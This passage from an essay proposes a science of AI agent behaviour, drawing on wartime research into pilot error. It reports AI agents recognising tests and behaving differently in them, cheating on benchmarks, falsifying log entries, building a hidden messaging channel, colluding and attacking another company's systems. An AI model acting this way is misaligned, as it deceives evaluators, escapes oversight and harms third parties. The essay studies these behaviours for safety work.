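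*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues more optimistically that liability, loss of assets and reputation will influence a competent AI agent if they help or hinder its goals and the agent learns of them. The market experiment and much of the purchasing experiment fit this argument. But the two conditions are hard to meet. Unlike a person, an agent that starts each task afresh will not know about last year's fine unless someone writes it into the agent's instructions or the developer retrains the model.

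*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes another possibility, an agent that obeys the law without any threat because it accepts the law as binding. Some models in the purchasing experiment came close to this. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the rule in nearly every wording, whatever the fine. But in the condition described above, its compliance fell to zero under a deadline, until the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what users ask.

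Törnberg points out that a bad reputation also may not follow an agent, because operators can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities. He would instead hold accountable the identifiable people or organisations that run the agents. For now this seems safer, because courts can fine a company and customers can leave it regardless of how the agent responds.

### Tests that the model recognises

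A pilot knows that a simulator check is a test, and she probably tries harder than usual. Her licence is still evidence of her skill, because she cannot show a skill she doesn't have. The check is weaker evidence of how careful she will be on an ordinary day, and most safety tests of AI models measure something closer to carefulness than to skill.

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Because the models were asked directly, the study doesn't show whether they would raise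 the question themselves or act on the answer. Its leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Later reports give similar evidence. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Using tools that read some of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, Anthropic's reviewers connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

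A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it than in real use. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told about the benchmark, so a test that it recognised would make it look more honest than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study from 3 November that found the opposite in OpenAI's models. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they heed warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, but they did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

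This is probably because many of the models misread the purpose of the test. Models heeded the warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so presumably took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the tests with real cases only approximately.

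Other evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports much higher evaluation awareness in Google's new model, with conflicting signs about its effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most a small effect on their answers. It also warns that counting how often a model mentions a test may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

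Running more tests does not correct the error that arises when a model behaves better in tests it recognises. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the tests it does not recognise and in 5% of real tasks. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1%, a fifth of the rate in real tasks. Running 30,000 tests instead of 300 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1%. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

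### What is easier to learn about AI systems

In some respects, researchers can learn more about an AI agent than about any human worker. The transcripts from OpenAI included the agents' written reasoning, whereas flight recorders don't store a pilot's thoughts. Even with some falsified entries, the transcripts were a much better starting point than a witness's memory.

Researchers can also repeat a situation and change one thing. Okamoto and colleagues gave each model the same request up to 25 times in every condition, and changed a single sentence between conditions. A human buyer would soon have noticed the repetition. Exact reruns can still be difficult, because some randomness may remain, a website that the agent visited may have changed, or the developer may no longer let anyone run the model.

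Törnberg wants to use copies of AI agents to study whole groups. In human societies, two organisations with different rules also differ in their staff, money and history, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the rules. With AI agents, a researcher can give identical populations the same tasks and resources and vary only the rules. The market experiment did this with only two agents at a time. The shared tendencies that make copies dangerous in use help research, because what a researcher learns from one copy applies to the others.

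Finally, researchers can partly look inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple statistical method, applied to the internal activity of six models, separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. This method could reveal awareness that does not appear in a model's output. But at a score of 0.7, it wrongly ranks about three in ten pairs of one test prompt and one real prompt, and outsiders usually cannot apply it to commercial models without the developer's help.

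### Three views of what an AI agent is

How much these differences matter depends partly on what kind of thing an AI agent is. One view is that it is software and system safety is enough to deal with it. Neither Leveson nor Dobbe goes that far, but their work gives this view its best support. A controller in STPA can be a person or a program, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether an agent has anything like motives. Leveson's constraints may also still apply when the model is replaced. For example, a rule that changes to shared software must be reviewed before they are made makes as much sense for next month's model as for this month's.

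The approach works poorly when agents change the system under analysis. At OpenAI, the agents created their own way to exchange messages, and a control diagram drawn beforehand would have lacked the connection that mattered most. An analyst could include such a connection only by anticipating what capable agents might invent. Collusion is a similar problem because it can arise between agents that each do their own task well.

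Törnberg starts from that problem. He treats agents as participants in a group whose results depend on its rules, and argues that they need institutions of their own rather than copies of human ones. In science, his main example, a human journal can rely on professional norms to find reviewers, and the effort of writing a paper limits how many are submitted. AI agents have no such norms and can write papers without limit. He therefore suggests that the agents' operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. He also wants reviewers from different operators, open appeals, and human authority over what the agents work on and which risks are acceptable.

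The market experiment supports Törnberg's general point, since the same models behaved very differently under different rules. But he accepts that nobody can assume that principles from human institutions will work for AI agents, and the journal that illustrates them is his own project. His experiments would also face the problem discussed on the previous pages, because agents that recognise an experiment may follow its rules only there. Institutions help less when a single agent refunds the wrong amount. The version that Pierucci and colleagues propose needs sanctions larger than an agent's gain, which are hard to set when the agent's motive is as unclear as it was at OpenAI.

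Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, argue that the same behaviour can have different sources, and that one should find the source before choosing a remedy. They distinguish two layers. The foundational layer is what the model can do and represent, including its architecture and memory. The second layer shapes how these capacities appear in use, at four levels: the individual agent's role and goals, its interaction with others, the constraints and measures of success it works under, and the wider rules of platforms and regulators. A behaviour that persists when someone changes the role, goals or rules probably comes from the foundational layer, while one that shifts probably comes from the second.

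In the purchasing experiment, Gemini 3 Flash changed its behaviour when one sentence changed, so a company using it could start by rewriting the instructions. GLM 4.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, often broke the rule under almost every condition, and an explicit instruction to obey the law raised its compliance by only 7 percentage points. Rewriting the instructions would do little there, and the company would do better to retrain the model, add an outside check or choose another model.

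The diagnosis is not fully reliable. A behaviour may persist only because nobody changed the condition that drives it, or shift because the model detected that it was being tested. The two layers also overlap. Zhang and colleagues place training on human ratings mainly in the second layer, but this training alters the model itself, so its effects can persist through new instructions and look foundational. Their article is a proposal and reports no experiment testing whether people can attribute behaviour to the correct layer. Varying conditions one by one also takes time, and a company whose agents are breaking into someone else's computers has to stop them before it knows which layer is responsible.

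## What a science of AI behaviour would need

A company can find the cause of an agent's misbehaviour faster if someone has already measured how the model behaves when its role, goals or rules change. Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms have similar measurements of people. Psychologists took more than thirty years to collect them, starting by asking pilots about their mistakes.

### How psychologists built up knowledge of human error

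The 460 errors that Fitts and Jones analysed in 1947 included operating the wrong control, forgetting to operate one and being unable to reach one. A companion report, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments. Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or watched someone else make. They accepted only first-hand accounts and collected them all anonymously, 29 years before NASA began collecting confidential reports.

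They sorted these errors into nine classes. The most common single error was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which made up 13% of the total. Another 17% were reversals, in which a pilot read an instrument the wrong way round and then made the problem worse, for example by steepening a turn instead of levelling out.

This gave engineers names for types of error and a list of problems to work on. It could not give them error rates, because nobody had counted how often pilots read the same instruments correctly. *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1949) describes such surveys as a way to identify and define problems, not as a substitute for controlled experiments.

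Experiments showed which designs would help. The small rubber wheel of 1943 had solved the problem for one pair of controls. In later laboratory tests, people recognised eleven knob shapes by touch with almost no errors, even when they wore gloves and held the knob for only about a second. Designers could now choose suitable shapes before an accident happened. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) also reports tests of instruments that show how far an aircraft is tilting. A version that rotated in the opposite direction from the standard one worked better, but the researchers had to consider whether old habits would confuse pilots who switched to it.

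Simulators let researchers study whole jobs. According to Roscoe, psychologists began in the late 1940s to measure how well training in a simulator carried over to real aircraft. Project Cadillac, which simulated the work of US Navy teams directing operations from the air, started in 1948 but ran no experiments until 1951.

Estimates of error rates took longer still. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) set out a way to estimate how much human error degrades a system, and the draft of the THERP handbook appeared in 1980. Good data remained scarce, and in the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was still comparing ways to obtain them. When NRC staff later compiled error data for a newer method, they still used expert judgement alongside records from real operations, simulators and experiments.

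NASA's confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976, gave aviation a steady supply of reports on errors that nobody had studied yet. It did not replace the earlier methods, because reports alone cannot establish how often an error occurs.

### What exists for AI

The idea of studying AI systems this way predates current chatbots. In "Machine behaviour", published in *Nature* in 2019, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed observing and experimenting on AI systems much as biologists do with animals. They wanted to study single machines, groups of machines, and people and machines together. Zhang and colleagues credit them with establishing that AI systems deserve this kind of study.

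Seven things would give researchers a knowledge of AI agents comparable to what they know about people at work. Parts of all seven exist.

| What researchers need | Counterpart for people | What exists for AI in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared vocabulary of errors | Classes of pilot error; slips, lapses and mistakes | Separate schemes from several research groups | One scheme that companies, researchers and regulators all use |
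| Error rates by task and condition | Handbooks such as THERP | Reliability figures for a few sets of tasks; METR's time horizons | Rates for specific dangerous errors in ordinary jobs |
| Usage figures | Flight hours | Companies' own logs and billing records | Public counts by type of task |
| Repeat measurement after every change | Pilots' simulator checks | Companies' tests before release; public leaderboards | The same large test on every version |
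| Experiments on groups | Team simulators | Small experiments, such as a simulated market with two firms | Large groups doing realistic work |
| Outside access to logs and models | Investigators' legal right to flight recorders | Agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI | Access that does not depend on the company's consent |
| Trained investigators | University laboratories and accident boards | Small teams at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research | An established way to train many more |

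The lack of a shared vocabulary holds back most of the other work that a science of AI behaviour needs. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that the AI industry has no good tools for measuring reliability, "or even a good definition" of it. If an agent miscalculates a refund but corrects the amount before paying, one company may count this as an error, another as a near miss and a third as a success. Their error rates would then not be comparable.

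Researchers could begin as Fitts and Jones did, by collecting several hundred detailed cases from different companies and sorting them by what the agent visibly did. Logs record each step an agent takes, so they would be better material than the pilots' memories Fitts and Jones relied on. The AI Incident Database cannot supply these cases because it relies mainly on news reports.

Researchers also need to choose their unit of study carefully. Zhang and colleagues treat a single answer as evidence about a model, but count it as agent behaviour only if it is part of a longer task or interaction. A low error rate on exam questions is therefore weak evidence about how often an agent makes errors during an hour of work.

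Usage figures are technically the easiest to provide. Suppose one company's agent pays 40 wrong refunds out of 400,000 in a year, and another's pays 10 out of 20,000. The second agent has fewer incidents, but its error rate is five times as high (1 in 2,000 compared with 1 in 10,000). Regulators receive incident reports under the AI incident laws, but they cannot calculate error rates without knowing how many tasks the agents handled.

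Psychologists once recorded by hand how people spent their time at work. Fitts describes how a colleague, Julien Christensen, noted every five seconds what navigators and radar operators were doing on 15-hour flights. He used these observations, 10,800 for one full flight, to work out how much time each activity took. An AI company could produce the same breakdown automatically by counting how often its agents send an email, make a payment or delete a file.

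Such figures would also show where improvement is worth the money. Fitts gives the example of a system in which the machines contribute an error of 10 and the people an error of 50. If the two are unrelated, the total is

√(10² + 50²) ≈ 51.

Perfect machines would reduce it to 50, a 2% improvement. Similarly, a company will gain little from buying a better model if most of its errors come from badly kept customer records.

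### The cost of measuring again after every update

Suppose an airline's refund agent makes errors in 1% of cases, and the supplier updates the model. The airline wants to know whether the error rate has doubled. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real doubling. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02, the number of runs it needs on each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²
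= 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001
≈ 2,300.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two accepted risks. A test with 130 runs would produce on average 1.3 errors before the update and 2.6 after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

At an assumed price of $2 a run, 2,300 runs cost $4,600. At ten minutes each, they take about 380 hours, or less than four hours with a hundred copies running at once. If the airline kept its results for the old version, it has to test only the new one.

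Checking the runs for errors may cost more than producing them. A program can check a refund against the fare rules at almost no cost. But if a person has to spend five minutes reading each transcript, the job takes about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, and the supplier may have released another update by then. Having a language model read the transcripts saves time but brings back the problem of a second reviewer who is not independent of the first.

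Rarer errors take many more runs to track. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the airline would need about 235,000 runs per version. It might do better to monitor real cases closely after the update. With 10,000 refunds a day, it would have enough cases in about 24 days, but the errors would affect customers in the meantime.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the airline tests twenty kinds of task after an update that changed nothing, it should expect about one to look worse by chance. Before rejecting the update, it can repeat the test on any task that looks worse.

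Having every customer of a model do all this separately would be wasteful. A public programme might follow ten models, each updated six times a year, and test every version on twenty common tasks. That would take 2.76 million runs, or about $5.5 million a year at $2 a run. Tasks lasting hours would cost far more. Still, $5.5 million is a small fraction of what Britain's aviation regulator spends in a year, so cost alone is a poor reason not to start.

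Some of the infrastructure exists. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) presents a standardised, third-party leaderboard that measures agents' cost as well as their performance. A safety programme would also have to replace its tasks regularly, because developers may train on any that become public, and include real cases, because models increasingly recognise tests.

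People can behave differently in a test than in ordinary activity for reasons other than recognising that they are being tested. In a 1939 study of road signs that Fitts cites, people with unlimited time could recognise warning symbols from 800 feet or more. When they drove along an unfamiliar road and called out each sign as they noticed it, they called them out at 200 to 400 feet. Similarly, an AI agent that finds a planted error when asked to look for one may miss the same error in the middle of another task.

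### Experiments on groups of agents

Researchers could not have used repeated runs of one agent to predict what about 1,200 agents did together at OpenAI. Törnberg would study groups directly by giving identical populations of agents different rules, the method mentioned in the previous section.

His examples come from scientific peer review. In one population, agents would have to review others' papers before submitting their own, while in another reviewing would be voluntary. Reviewers could judge a paper separately or discuss it first. A factorial design, which tries every combination of rules, would also show how the rules affect one another. An incentive that sustains cooperation under one set of rules may encourage careless reviews or collusion under another.

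Törnberg would measure collective capability and collective alignment separately. Collective capability is how well the group does its work, which researchers could test with problems that have known answers or with papers containing planted errors. Collective alignment is whether the group keeps to its authorised goals and resists unauthorised coordination. A group could become more capable but less aligned, as the agents at OpenAI did when they pooled their discoveries to attack another company. He adds that no experiment can show whether the authorised goals are themselves legitimate.

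These experiments would need many agents, because the agents in a group influence one another and each group therefore counts as one observation. Suppose half of all groups start to coordinate without permission under the usual rules, and a researcher hopes a new rule will cut that share to a quarter. If she accepts the same risks of error as in the airline example, she needs nearly 60 groups under each rule. With 50 agents in a group, that is almost 6,000 agents in total. Finding out whether two rules reinforce or weaken each other takes about four times as many groups, if that effect is as large as the effect of one rule.

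Törnberg's article is a proposal and reports no results. He has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents with machine-readable rules and a public log of what agents do. This makes it convenient for experiments, although he would be testing his own design. The simulated markets described in the previous section come closest to a completed trial, but each had only two firms.

Safety is a practical obstacle to experiments on groups of agents, because researchers would deliberately give the agents a way to communicate, which OpenAI's agents had to find for themselves. Researchers could start with models too weak to break into other systems, but the results might not apply to stronger models.

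### Who would do the measuring

The psychologists of the 1940s had two advantages that AI researchers lack. They did not have to negotiate access with a private company, because they worked for the armed forces, which owned the aircraft and employed the pilots. They were also numerous. According to Roscoe, the American army's aviation psychology programme had about 200 officers, 750 enlisted men and 500 civilians by the summer of 1945, though most of its work was selecting and training airmen. The branch at Wright Field that studied equipment had 56 people in its first year, while the METR team inside Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have six each.

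None of the wartime specialists had trained in human factors, because the field did not exist yet. Alexander Williams opened a laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1946, Chapanis and two colleagues published the first textbook in 1949, and Fitts's laboratory at Ohio State University produced its first doctorates in 1952. The Navy renewed its contract with the Illinois laboratory for 20 consecutive years. Most people who investigate AI agents today also trained in other fields, and a similar commitment of public money would help train their successors.

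Governments now do some of this work. AISI tests models, though it cannot demand access to them, and European bodies are writing the standards for high-risk systems. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on running benchmark evaluations. In a comment on that draft, the Princeton University group behind the reliability study noted that such evaluations measure accuracy almost exclusively, although NIST's own framework for AI risk treats reliability as fundamental. The group offered its metrics as a remedy.

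The same Princeton University researchers sent a similar reply to a request for information on the security of AI agents, based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Officials evidently want such data. But a university group that chooses its own projects can stop producing it at any time, so an agency that relies on error rates needs someone with a duty to keep producing them.

A government that buys AI services could get part of this access without a new law. Its contracts could require suppliers to report usage by type of task, give notice of every model change and keep logs for investigators. These terms would cover only the government's own use, but the wartime research also began with a single large customer.

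### Do the findings expire with each model?

The strongest objection to the programme is that the AI behaviour researchers would be measuring keeps changing. One finding about cheating held for four days, until the next version of the model behaved differently. If most findings are like that, a handbook of AI errors would be out of date before it was published.

Research on human error suggests that some classes of error outlast the equipment on which they were first found. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) tested whether the 1947 classes of pilot error still worked for later errors in flying, driving and using computers. The classes of control error carried over better than those of instrument error, and drivers and computer users made very similar control errors. But people had hardly changed in those forty years, whereas the AI systems whose errors are being classified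 are themselves replaced.

Several studies from earlier sections show how findings about AI have held up, although most of the researchers had other aims.

| Finding | Models compared | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time | 15 models from three developers, over about two years | Yes, consistency stayed low |
| Models often give the same wrong answer | Hundreds of models from many developers | Yes across developers, and more so among accurate models |
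| Models can distinguish tests from real use | Twelve models, including three commercial families | Yes, and the newest model in each family did best |
| Models report too much confidence | The same 15 models as in the first row | Less and less, because calibration improved |
| A small, unlikely fine makes a model break a rule | Twelve models | Only in some models |
| A model cheats even when told the task is a benchmark | Two versions of Claude Fable | No, it largely stopped with the next version |

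The findings that held up concern broad tendencies, while those that did not mostly concern how strongly a model reacts to a particular sentence. One possible reason is that developers can train directly against cheating or overconfidence, whereas shared errors may come from training data and methods that most developers share. Six findings over two years are not enough to establish this. The study of shared errors also compared models from different companies rather than successive versions of the same model. A new way of building models could end even the regularities that have lasted so far.

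Outdated findings are less of a problem when the measurement is quick to repeat. The refund test above takes an afternoon, so the airline can measure the new error rate on the day of an update. Researchers could name the exact versions they tested and publish a short test with their findings, so that others can check whether the results hold for later versions.

This works poorly for research on people who use AI. An experiment on whether loan officers catch an agent's errors may take months, because the officers need time to get used to the system and researchers can't run many copies of them at once. By the time it ends, the agent may make fewer errors, and different ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by deliberately varying the rate and type of error, as the experiment with AI-drawn diagrams did. The results would then apply to any agent within that range, including future ones.

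The objection remains strong for decisions about future models. A company that writes a safety case before a training run cannot test the new model yet, so it has to rely on whatever has persisted from one model to the next. If the last model cheated on tests or attacked other systems, the company should assume that the next one will too until tests show otherwise. But it should not count the last model's good behaviour in the new model's favour until someone has repeated the test on the new model.
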